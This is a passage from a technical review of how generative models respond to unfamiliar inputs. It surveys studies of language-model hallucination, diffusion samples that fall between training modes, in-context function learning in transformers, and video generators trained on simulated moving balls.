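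The same reasoning applies to diffusion models, even though they minimise a squared error. A network that ignored the customer's photograph would still receive the partly noised image, and the best noise prediction from that image alone would generate ordinary chairs. If the signal from the photograph faded completely, the generator would probably draw a brown, straight-backed chair instead of the customer's red chair with a missing leg. Partial fading could produce other defaults. Generators can also copy the nearest training video or apply a familiar function that roughly fits the examples in a prompt.

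### Language models on unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, is the closest test on generators. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, on exam-style multiple-choice questions and on trivia. Before fine-tuning, they tested the model to measure how unfamiliar each question was. For trivia, they counted its wrong answers in twelve attempts.

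Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning has difficulty teaching a model to answer questions about facts it never learned. The model can still reduce its loss on these examples by learning a good blind guess:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

where s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. This is the optimal constant solution for only part of the training data. The model should then give the same guess when it meets unfamiliar questions later.

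To test this, they varied how fine-tuning treated the unfamiliar examples.

| Type of fine-tuning | Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Responses as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, target answers | Answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Approached an even spread |
| Multiple choice, target answers | Half B, half C | Approached half B, half C |
| Trivia, target answers | Correct answers | More wrong answers |
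| Trivia, target answers | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Both tests, rewards | Abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer | More guesses |
| Both tests, rewards | Abstaining costs nothing | More abstentions |

The second row distinguishes this hypothesis from reversion to the average of all the fine-tuning data. The familiar examples had answers spread evenly over the four letters. If half the examples had been unfamiliar, the overall average would have been 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. The model instead approached an even split between B and C. Another trivia experiment assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, and the model then answered "I don't know" at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

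The reward experiments show how scoring sets the default. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 on average. Guessing was therefore better than abstaining when abstaining also lost 3 points, but worse when abstaining scored 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that standard training and tests reward language models in general for guessing over admitting uncertainty.

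For longer answers, a model's default seems to be a familiar kind of answer with parts of the input filled in, so it is not entirely a blind guess. When asked for the premise of "Sam and Friends", a series of short puppet films, one fine-tuned model invented a story about a yellow dog called Sam. The details were false, but the name came from the question.

These experiments show how training shapes a model's response when it has little useful information, but not whether a model would override information it does have. The model may simply lack the fact it needs, so the experiments do not establish fallback in the strict sense. Kang, Wallace and colleagues add that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

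Later work supports some of this picture. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on nonexistent concepts and finds that they behave much as they do on rare ones. In a preliminary experiment, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) examines a model trained on invented biographies. The model gave false details about people absent from its training data, but with less confidence than it had in its answers about people in that data. Reversion toward a broad default would lower confidence in this way, although the model's answers were still far from indicating that it lacked the information.

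Models also make this kind of error when the facts are familiar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is usual for short distances but leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

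In a second test, the models read a description that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. In the names-only version, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for those errors.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that were more frequent in the training data. Their theorem shows how a frequent association can determine the answer, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two competing interpretations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. For the everyday questions, they took the misleading cues from a dataset of word associations, so the link to training frequency is indirect. The best models also make few errors, which shows that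 a strong association does not always determine the answer.

### Diffusion samples between training modes

Diffusion models can produce strange outputs without any distribution shift. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow normal distributions with centres, or modes, at 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Among the 100 million numbers the model generated, some fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data. These errors became less common with more training data, and moving the third mode from 3 to 4 made them much rarer between 2 and 4.

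The cause lies in how the network learns the score, the derivative of log p(x), which gives the direction the sampler should move a number to make it more probable. Between the modes at 1 and 2, the score changes direction abruptly. Without added noise, it is about −189 at x = 1.49, a strong push toward 1, and about +189 at x = 1.51, a strong push toward 2. A neural network learns a smoother curve with weaker pushes around 1.5, so a number that arrives there late in sampling may not reach either mode. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the exact one, they saw no samples between the modes.

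Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother on purpose, either by penalising large weights or by using fewer training examples. Both changes produced more samples between the modes. They also proved a lower bound on the density that a model assigns at distance δ from a region of real data:

p_θ(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

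Here C is the model's lowest density at the region's edge, S limits the size of the score, and L limits how quickly the score can change. A small L forces the model to leave more probability outside the data. The boundary can be sharper when L is large, but this is not guaranteed.

The evidence from images is less direct. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had missing or extra fingers. They interpret these hands as mixtures of familiar ones. The smoothness account is plausible here, but researchers can't repeat the one-dimensional control because nobody can write down the exact score for photographs of hands.

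The choice of sampler matters too. The original diffusion sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a popular faster one, DDIM, usually follows a deterministic path from the starting noise. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, analysed both on mixtures of well-separated normal distributions. Late in sampling, a point moves rapidly toward the line between its two nearest modes and then travels along that line. The midpoint repels it, but only weakly at close range. A point that starts at distance d from the midpoint cannot get farther than ϑ away until the remaining time τ satisfies

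τ ≥ (1/Λ) · log(ϑ/d)

where Λ is an upper limit on the rate of escape. If too little time remains, a deterministic path ends between the modes. Random noise can push the point far enough from the midpoint for the repulsion to take over.

Ashiq and colleagues derived this result with the exact score, so an individual path can get stuck even without a smooth learned score. Smoothness probably still affects how often paths get stuck, because with an exact score, exact steps and the correct starting distribution, both samplers reproduce the data distribution, which has almost no probability between the modes. In experiments with a trained network and 25 modes, DDIM produced more samples between modes than DDPM whether it took a few large steps or many small ones, so skipped steps do not explain the difference. Adding a few noisy steps at the end reduced the error.

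These errors make outputs less like the training data and usually occur on familiar inputs, so they are not fallback. They could still distort a test for fallback. If a generator sometimes draws chairs with five legs for ordinary customers, a five-legged drawing of the three-legged chair is weak evidence of the effect of shift. An experimenter needs the error rate on familiar inputs for comparison.

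### A transformer that executes programs

A controlled study of a small transformer shows how much the coverage of the training data can matter. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 59.5-million-parameter model to execute programs in MicroPy, a simple programming language that can express any computation. The model predicts one small step at a time, such as looking up a variable or choosing a branch. A separate procedure deletes finished intermediate work to keep the model's input short.

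The training programs were random and took at most 128 lines to execute. The test set contained 252 programs written by people for tasks such as binary multiplication and logic puzzles, some of which took thousands of lines. The model predicted every token correctly, including on a run of 7,552 lines. Although the full programs were new and much longer, each step used operations that the training data covered. This is strong evidence that the model inferred structure within the language, though it comes from a single training run.

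Xu and colleagues then describe two failures of models trained on narrower data. In one, the model had to merge two lists into a list of 52 entries, longer than any merged list in its training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, then wrote the object name "obj182" instead of "obj47", and completed the remaining 200 or so tokens without error. The correct name was in the prompt but not among the model's ten most probable choices. In the other, every function in the training data had taken at least one argument. On a program with a function that took none, the model made 7 token errors over 3,544 lines, all near the calls to that function, and the program failed.

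They interpret both cases as the model degrading "into the relevant prior", because the outputs kept a familiar form. The wrong object name only partly fits this reading. It was a valid name in the right place, but the reported details don't show that "obj182" was more common in training than "obj47". The model may have fallen back on the usual format while producing an almost arbitrary name.

The main model's training data included long merged lists and functions without arguments, and it made neither error on the same examples. Broader coverage fixed the failures by making these structures familiar, so the result does not show how the model would handle a structure that was also missing from its own training data.

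## What transformers do with prompt examples from an unfamiliar task

Suppose a prompt lists the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9), followed by the input 5. A transformer with the right training answers 15, even though the rule isn't in the prompt. This form of in-context learning gives researchers unusual control, because they choose both the functions used in training and the function behind the prompt. The class of functions used in training is the training prior, and the pairs in the prompt are the evidence.

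To build each training sequence, a program picks a random function f from the chosen class, draws random inputs and writes out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The transformer predicts each f(x) from everything before it, and training minimises the squared error. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and prompts the transformer with input-output pairs from a function outside the class.

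### New functions of a familiar form

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of twenty inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, with random coefficients w. Twenty pairs of x and f(x) without noise determine the coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard fitting method, makes no error with twenty or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 after twenty pairs and 0.0006 after forty, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

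The model had evidently learned a method that works for linear functions in general, since recalling a similar function from training would not explain its accuracy. It saw about 32 million random functions, and the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. Another version, trained on only 10,000 functions, did about as well, even though its best match would have left an error of 0.5.

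The method tolerated some shifts better than others. Tripling the coefficients raised the error after forty pairs to only 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. When each input coordinate kept the same sign across the examples and the final question used a different combination of signs, the error was only 0.004. But all these prompts came from linear functions, the class the model was trained on, so it could answer correctly without using any other kind of function.

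A transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on small ReLU networks could also learn linear functions from a prompt, with an error of 0.01 after a hundred input-output pairs. Two ReLU units can reproduce a linear function exactly, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so the training class already contained linear functions.

### Fitting a line to a parabola

Now suppose a transformer has trained only on straight lines, y = ax + b, and the prompt contains five points from the parabola y = x²: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). Many curves pass through these points, but no straight line does, so the evidence rules out the entire training class. If the model still answers with the line that has the smallest squared error, that line passes through the average point, (2, 6), with slope

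Σ(x − 2)(y − 6) / Σ(x − 2)² = 40 / 10 = 4

which gives y = 4x − 2.

| x | Parabola | Best line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −10 | −14 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| 6 | 36 | 22 | −14 |
| 10 | 100 | 38 | −62 |

Between 0 and 4 the line is never off by more than 2, so testing the model only in that range could make it look nearly right. The error grows quickly outside that range. More points from the same range would hardly help, because the best line for a very large number of evenly spaced points is y = 4x − 2.67.

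This error differs from drift toward the optimal constant solution because the line y = 4x − 2 depends closely on the prompt. Five other points from the same parabola, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, would give the flat line y = 2. Drift would instead move predictions toward the average training output, which would be 0 for every x if positive and negative slopes and intercepts were equally common in training. The model uses the points in the prompt to choose a line, but the training prior restricts it to lines, much as the chair generator kept the customer's red paint and added a fourth leg.

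In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ran an experiment similar to this example. They trained a transformer only on lines, then prompted it with examples from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine wave. Its predictions roughly followed the line of best fit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more widely in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained one transformer on linear functions of twenty inputs, one on weighted sums of the squared inputs, and one on small ReLU networks, then tested each on all three classes. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model of each class directly to the pairs in the prompt. As the prompts grew longer, each transformer's error on unfamiliar functions approached that of the ordinary model for the class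 it had been trained on.

Two methods can have the same average error and still make different predictions, but the error curves also had the same peak. On unfamiliar functions, error peaked at exactly twenty pairs both for the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions and for linear regression with twenty coefficients. With twenty pairs, the regression can fit every point exactly, but when the points come from another kind of function, this may take extreme coefficients that predict badly elsewhere. With more pairs, an exact fit is no longer possible, and the coefficients become more moderate.

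The experiment is also good evidence that the training functions shaped the errors. The three transformers had the same architecture but were trained on different functions, and their errors differed accordingly.

### Choosing among several familiar classes

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes together and tested it on four unfamiliar types of function: square roots, cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and small networks of sigmoid units. On each type, it did about as well as the best of the three single-class transformers. They call this a low-test-error preference, meaning that the model tends to use whichever training function has the smallest error on the examples in the prompt.

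Suppose training included both straight lines and V shapes, y = a|x| + b, and the prompt contains the parabola's five points from x = −2 to x = 2. The total squared error is 14 for the best line, y = 2, and 1.14 for the best V, about y = 2.14|x| − 0.57. If the two were equally probable beforehand and the assumed noise variance is 1, Bayes' rule makes the V exp((14 − 1.14)/2), or about 620, times as probable as the line. At x = 4 the V gives 8 and the line gives 2, while the correct answer is 16, so choosing the better class reduces the error but does not remove it.

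For an ideal learner trained on clusters of linear functions, the prediction is a weighted average over the clusters. Wang and colleagues analyse how a prompt changes the ratio of the weights on two clusters, α and β:

new ratio = old ratio × exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_error)

In long prompts, Ψ_input is positive if the prompt's inputs are closer to α's training inputs than to β's. The theorem states that Ψ_error is zero or positive if α's function fits the prompt's pairs better than β's does. The proof needs conditions that the paper calls mild, but one of them, read literally, requires every eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ to be at least 1 for each example x. This is impossible for inputs with more than one dimension, because xxᵀ then always has an eigenvalue of 0.

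The evidence for this preference is therefore mainly experimental, and it also has gaps. One calculation with four clusters gave larger weights to clusters with smaller errors, but it used the formula for the ideal learner, not a trained transformer. In the test with a real transformer, the model trained on ReLU networks was the best of the three single-class models on all four unfamiliar types, so a mixed model that always treated unfamiliar functions as ReLU networks would have produced the same result.

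Yadlowsky and colleagues provide clearer evidence of switching. Their transformer, trained on both lines and sine waves, predicted a line when the prompt came from a line and a wave when it came from a wave. For weighted sums of the two, its predictions were reasonable when one component dominated, but became erratic and followed neither class when both contributed substantially. Those errors are not fallback, because they show no clear shift toward the training data. The preference for familiar classes seems to predict the model's behavior mainly when one of those classes fits the prompt tolerably well.

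### How diverse training tasks change the result

The transformers described so far were trained on functions from across a class. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a class training must cover for a transformer to generalize to the rest. They used linear functions of ten inputs whose coefficients form a vector of length 1, so each function corresponds to a point on a sphere. They drew training functions only from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle φ from 15° to 180°, which covers the whole sphere. They then tested the transformers on functions from narrow bands at increasing distances from that pole, almost to the opposite one.

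With caps narrower than about 120°, the transformers learned a specialized solution that was accurate inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they were about equally accurate over the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. Adding noise to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°.

Exact Bayesian inference would not make this transition, because at best it selects the nearest function inside the cap. Many of the transformers did better on functions far from the cap, and Goddard and colleagues think this is because they failed to learn the exact Bayesian solution.

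Specialization also helped on familiar functions. When the prompt was short, transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares because their training prior narrowed down the functions that fit the few examples. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a related proof that choosing training tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to shift and the number of examples a model needs.

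The number of training functions matters separately from how widely they are spread. Goddard and colleagues mapped both effects by training 480 transformers on caps of twelve widths, with 4 to 2,048 training functions. The resulting phase diagram has three regions.

| Training functions | Cap | Error on new functions inside the cap | Error near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Any width | Large | Large |
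| Enough | Narrow | Small | Large |
| Enough | Wide | Small | Small |

In the top row, the model fits its training functions but does not learn a method for new ones. The boundaries depend on both the number of functions and the width of the cap, since a few functions spread over a wide cap leave large gaps. Changing the number of layers from two to ten or changing the number of inputs did not move the 120° threshold.

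Other researchers have found a transition that depends only on the number of training tasks. According to *The Illusion of Replacement*, below a critical number the model behaves as if the prompt must come from one of a small set of training tasks. Above that number, the model approaches ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small coefficients. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this transition still occurs when the training tasks are unevenly distributed, and does not depend on the test tasks.

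Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions beyond linear regression. When the output was a yes-or-no label, the threshold was about 135°. For small ReLU networks with twelve parameters, it was about 60° when all the parameters came from one sphere and about 135° when each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere. In every case the test functions differed from the training functions only in their parameters, which is a milder shift than changing the formula itself, as in going from lines to parabolas. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on up to about a million linear functions and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or ReLU networks.

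### Combinations of familiar tasks

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation of which new functions a model can handle. They analyse a transformer with one layer and a simplified form of attention, which predicts

ŷ = xᵀΓc, where c = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here x is the new input, the sum runs over the n examples in the prompt, and Γ is a matrix learned in training. With standard normal inputs and a long prompt, c approaches the coefficients of the function behind the prompt. Training makes Γ keep the directions in which coefficients varied and remove the others.

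Suppose half the training functions depended only on x₁ and the other half only on x₂. The new function 3x₁ + 4x₂ depends on both, which no training function did, but Γ keeps both directions, so the prediction is correct. If the new function is 3x₁ + 4x₃, Γ removes the x₃ part and the model predicts 3x₁. No number of further examples would help, because Γ discards the information they add about x₃.

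Kwon and colleagues prove that with very long prompts, the expected squared error for functions tilted by an angle θ out of the span (the set of all combinations of the training directions) is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of training directions and σ² is the noise variance. Inside the span θ is 0 and only the noise remains. A standard six-layer transformer showed the same pattern. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also found that transformers fail when the new coefficients are at right angles to those in training.

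*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2024) proved that after the simplified transformer is trained on linear functions, its error on any other kind of function is that of the best linear predictor plus a term that depends on the prompt. But x enters the formula for ŷ only once, so for a given prompt the prediction is always linear in x, and no training data could make this network produce a parabola. A full transformer has no such restriction, so the experiments that retrained full transformers on other classes of function are better evidence that training data causes the failure.

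The span also doesn't explain some results. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on narrow caps failed elsewhere on the sphere, even though a 15° cap contains vectors that lean slightly in each of the ten directions and so spans the whole space. Results on nonlinear functions are mixed. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on three cosine waves separately, and it could also predict their sums. The same was true of three polynomials. But training on the mixture of lines and sine waves led to erratic predictions on sums, possibly because those sine waves varied in frequency and so did not form a small set of fixed directions.

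*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) gives a more favourable example that is closer to image generation. The training data consisted of points from the outline and eyes of a face, with no mouth. When the points in the prompt formed a smile, the transformer generated new points in the same shape. It may have learned to place points near those in the prompt, which works for many shapes because it requires no knowledge of faces.

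### From small transformers to language models

Changing the range of functions these small models are trained on changes how they handle an unfamiliar prompt. Running the same experiment on a large language model would require retraining it, and outsiders rarely know what its original training data contains.

Wang and colleagues ran indirect tests on Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. In one, the model had to spell its answers backwards, so the correct response to "hot" in an antonym task was "dloc". The model more often reversed "hot", giving "toh". The researchers argue that reversing a given word is the more common task in training. But that task is also simpler, taking one step instead of two, so frequency may not explain the error.

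In another test, Llama-3-8B had to learn a random rule that sorted words into ten groups. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although it did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. A small transformer trained on such rules learned them, but with a smaller vocabulary and much shorter word vectors, so Llama's failure could reflect the task's difficulty as well as its unfamiliarity. Random guesses also do not point toward any training pattern.

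Newer language models do well on some functions that are probably new to them. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy points from randomly generated curves. With more points, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, which is the best possible method when it knows how the curves were generated. The models also beat a rule that copies the nearest example, but this is a weak comparison because the noise had the same variance as the curves. Always answering 0, the average over all curves, would therefore have done at least as well as copying.

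Akata and colleagues then tried to infer the models' training prior from their predictions. For curves with one input, the predictions looked most typical of very rough functions, and fine-tuning on smooth curves made them more typical of smooth ones. However, the scoring method is biased towards rough functions, and it also rated predictions from a method designed for smooth curves as rough. Correcting for this bias changed the result in some cases, but the models' prior still seemed to favour functions that vary over short distances.

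## Video models trained only on simulated moving balls

Simulated videos let researchers control the training data, which they can't do in tests of large language models. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional videos of simple coloured shapes. They knew every speed and size in the training set, the law behind each motion, and how far each test was outside the training range.

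### Three motions and a measure of error

The world is a square 10 units wide, and each video covers 3.2 seconds in 32 frames. In the uniform-motion task, one ball crosses the scene at constant speed. In the collision task, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the parabola task, a ball starts with some horizontal speed and falls under constant gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

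The generator receives the first three frames and produces the rest. Collisions always happen after the fourth frame, so the input shows how fast both balls are moving before they meet. The three frames and the law of motion therefore determine the correct continuation.

Training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units per second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The out-of-range tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or out-of-range values for both. Each task had training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and three sizes of diffusion transformer (a diffusion model that denoises with a transformer), with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million weights.

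These transformers started from random weights. A second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses each video into a smaller array of numbers for the transformer and turns the transformer's output back into frames. Kang, Yue and colleagues pretrained the VAE on ordinary pictures and videos, then kept it fixed.

To score a generated video, a program locates each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels and calculates its velocity from the change between frames. The error is

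e = (1 / (N·|T|)) Σ_i Σ_t |v_it − v̂_it|

where N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, v_it is the measured velocity of ball i in frame t, and v̂_it is the true velocity. In collisions, only frames after the impact count. If a ball that should move at 0.5 moves at 1 throughout, the error is 0.5. Even the simulator's own videos of uniform motion score 0.010, because pixels give only an approximate position.

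### More data and larger models

Using a larger model and more data reduced error within the training range. For uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for the largest trained on 3 million, close to the 0.010 floor. On out-of-range tests, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high.

Training on more data did not steadily reduce the error outside the training range. For the middle-sized model, the out-of-range error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A still larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better on uniform motion. For collisions and parabolas, errors were also small within the training range and large outside it. Training for three times as many steps made little difference, so the large errors were probably not just the result of stopping training too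 early.

The VAE did not lose the motion either. When the researchers compressed true videos of uniform motion and decompressed them without a diffusion step, the error was 0.0105, compared with 0.0099 for the originals. They also tried giving the collision model the balls' initial state as numbers or as a written description. Outside the training range, the numbers raised the error slightly and the text raised it much more.

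The average error of 0.427 doesn't show the direction of the mistakes, and it includes both balls with unfamiliar speeds and balls that were unfamiliar only in size.

### Imitation of the closest training case

To find the direction of the errors, the researchers trained the model on videos of slow balls, with speeds from 1 to 1.25, and fast balls, with speeds from 3.75 to 4, but none in between. When the input frames showed a ball with an intermediate speed, the generated ball's speed tended to drift toward one of the two training ranges rather than toward the average training speed of 2.5.

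The drift depended on the width of the gap. When the gap was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Putting back part of the missing range also improved its predictions, even though the total number of videos stayed at 200,000. The model could therefore handle speeds it had never seen if training speeds lay close by on both sides, much as it could handle collisions when the surrounding speed combinations were familiar.

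Kang, Yue and colleagues call this behaviour case-based generalization, meaning that the model imitates a similar training case instead of applying a general rule. Their best-known evidence is the slow ball that reverses direction when the training data include mirror-image videos. They plotted each generated ball's velocity against its velocity in the input frames, which ranged from 1 to 2.5. Negative velocities, which indicate a reversed ball, appeared only for the model trained with mirrored videos.

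The researchers' suggestion that a mirrored video was the closest match is less clear. The slowest training balls moved at 2.5, so a ball moving right at 1 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest rightward one and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. The reversals may have occurred because slow motion is hard to see. Between the first and third frames, a ball with a speed of 1 moves about 2.6 pixels in a picture 128 pixels wide, so the input contains only a faint sign of its direction. The reversals were occasional, and the paper gives no rate. Mirroring was the default in the other training runs unless the researchers state otherwise, so reversals may account for some of the error in the main tests.

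### Color, size, velocity and shape

A training case can resemble the input in one respect and differ in another, so the researchers tested which features decide the match. They took two features at a time, linked them in training and reversed the link in the test. For example, one model trained on red balls and blue squares and then received frames of a red square. In the video it generated, the square immediately turned into a red ball. Blue balls likewise became blue squares.

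| Features in conflict | Feature that changed | How consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Shape | In all 1,400 test cases |
| Size and shape | Shape | Same pattern, no count given |
| Velocity and shape | Shape | In all 1,400 cases of a repeat with another VAE |
| Color and size | Size | In all 202 cases with two extreme sizes, but only slightly over a continuous range |
| Color and velocity | Velocity | Large changes of speed, and no ball changed color |
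| Size and velocity | Usually neither | Velocity gave way slightly more at extreme values |

The researchers conclude from these comparisons that the model is most likely to preserve color, followed by size, velocity and then shape. As a control, they trained on red balls only, which removed the conflict with color. The model then kept sizes and speeds accurately, even at the extremes. The changes in the table therefore come from the link between features in the training data. The order stayed the same in the comparisons they repeated with the VAE from CogVideo, an openly available video generator.

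They attribute this to the model's tendency to change the picture as little as possible. Turning a square into a ball of the same color alters a few pixels at the corners, whereas turning it blue alters nearly all of them. They tested this with red rings and blue balls. A ring can become a ball of the same color only if its empty center fills in, which is a large change. The model no longer always kept the color and changed the shape; a ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

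The order is therefore best treated as specific to these colors, sizes and shapes. A large difference in shape might well outweigh a small difference in color. If the same explanation held for photographs, it would fit the chair generator that keeps the red paint and adds a leg, since a leg covers far fewer pixels than the paint.

### New combinations of familiar objects

In the same study, Kang, Yue and colleagues got a much more favourable result using PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene has a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. The researchers kept ten templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. The objects start at rest, so the model received only the first frame.

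Ten people watched the generated videos and judged on first impression whether the events obeyed the laws of physics.

| Model | Training templates | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million weights | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million weights | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million weights | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million weights | 60 | 3% | 24% |

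A new template differs from a ball that moves too fast because it combines objects that all appeared in training, and even the set of six templates included every possible pair of them. If the model can continue each fall and each collision correctly, it can produce the new scene by joining those events. It can't produce a speed of 6 by joining events from videos with speeds of 4 or less. The small transformers that learned functions from a prompt showed a similar difference between sums of familiar components and components missing from training.

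Simpler tests support this account. One model was trained on videos of a blue square moving beside a resting red ball, and videos of a red ball bouncing off a wall beside a resting blue square. In tests where both objects moved, it continued both motions correctly. Another model learned collisions and bounces from separate videos and could then produce a collision followed by a bounce. But when no bounce in the training data included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

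New combinations can still be hard, though. A red square is also a new combination of a familiar color and a familiar shape, and the model got every one of those wrong. In that training set, color predicted shape perfectly, so the model could treat the two as one feature without penalty. Sixty templates show each object in many different groups, so such shortcuts are much less reliable.

The drop from 67% to 10% could reflect the greater variety of templates, the larger number of videos, or both, because going from 6 to 60 templates also raised the number of videos from 600,000 to 6 million. The uniform-motion results suggest that more videos alone would not have been enough, although they come from a different kind of test.

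The percentages also can't be compared directly with the velocity errors, because the viewers did not see the correct outcome, and a ball that rolls somewhat too fast may look natural. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the true videos, the model trained on 60 templates scored 32.4 decibels on familiar templates and 27.3 on new ones, so a gap in accuracy remained. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because when a ball and an opening differ in width by less than a pixel, the first frame doesn't show whether the ball will fit through.

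### How far the results reach

Few experiments on generators meet the criteria for fallback as fully as this one. The input determines the correct answer, the errors shift toward the training data, and changing the training data changes the errors. The models also predict motion under the same laws almost perfectly when inputs are within the training range, which rules out a general inability to draw moving balls.

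The claim that video generators cannot learn physical laws by scaling alone is harder to support. The largest model had 456 million weights, which is small for a video generator, and the out-of-range results cover only worlds with one or two objects and a single type of motion. The training videos from such a world fit the law of inertia, but they fit equally well a law that all balls move at speeds between 1 and 4. The study shows that this kind of model tends toward the second law when the data fit both, but a model trained on more varied videos might learn the first.

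In one experiment, Kang, Yue and colleagues tested the effect of broader training data by taking Stable Video Diffusion, an open model pretrained on internet videos, and fine-tuning it on uniform motion for 300,000 steps. Its error was 0.051 in range and 0.908 out of range, both worse than for the middle-sized model trained from scratch. They attribute this to how different internet videos are from plain moving balls. Because the fine-tuned model was also less accurate in range, the result is weak evidence about what pretraining can add.

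### A model with motion built in

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, kept the simulator and changed the architecture. Their model reduces each frame to a short list of positions and widths, which describe where features lie in the picture. From the three input frames it calculates how fast these numbers are changing and how fast that change is itself changing, in other words a velocity and an acceleration. It then predicts one frame at a time:

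new acceleration = acceleration + f(velocity, position)
new velocity = velocity + new acceleration
new position = position + new velocity

Only f is a trained network, and the additions are fixed. If a ball's first three positions are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, its velocity is 0.6 per frame and its acceleration is 0. As long as f outputs 0, the next position is 1.8, and the same calculation would work at ten times the speed.

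The researchers trained both this model and a diffusion transformer like the original study's on five tasks, using speeds from 1 to 4, and tested them at speeds from 0.05 to 6. They measured errors in position instead of velocity. With a separate model for each task, the diffusion model's average error rose from 0.069 within the training range to 0.369 outside it, while the new model's rose only from 0.044 to 0.057. The new model had 4.1 million weights, so its advantage did not come from size.

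This reproduces the original failure and shows that the videos contain enough information to avoid it, but it's less clear how much of the law the new model learned from them. With constant speed or constant gravity, acceleration doesn't change, so the correct value of f is 0 and the fixed additions are enough to predict the motion. The same is true of a third task, in which a ball grows or shrinks at a steady rate. Only collisions and bounces off the ground require the network to learn more than f = 0. The gap between in-range and out-of-range error was largest on those two tasks, at 0.027 and 0.018, compared with 0.009 or less on the others. But the diffusion model's gaps there were 0.134 and 0.179, so the new design helped even on the tasks where f = 0 isn't enough.

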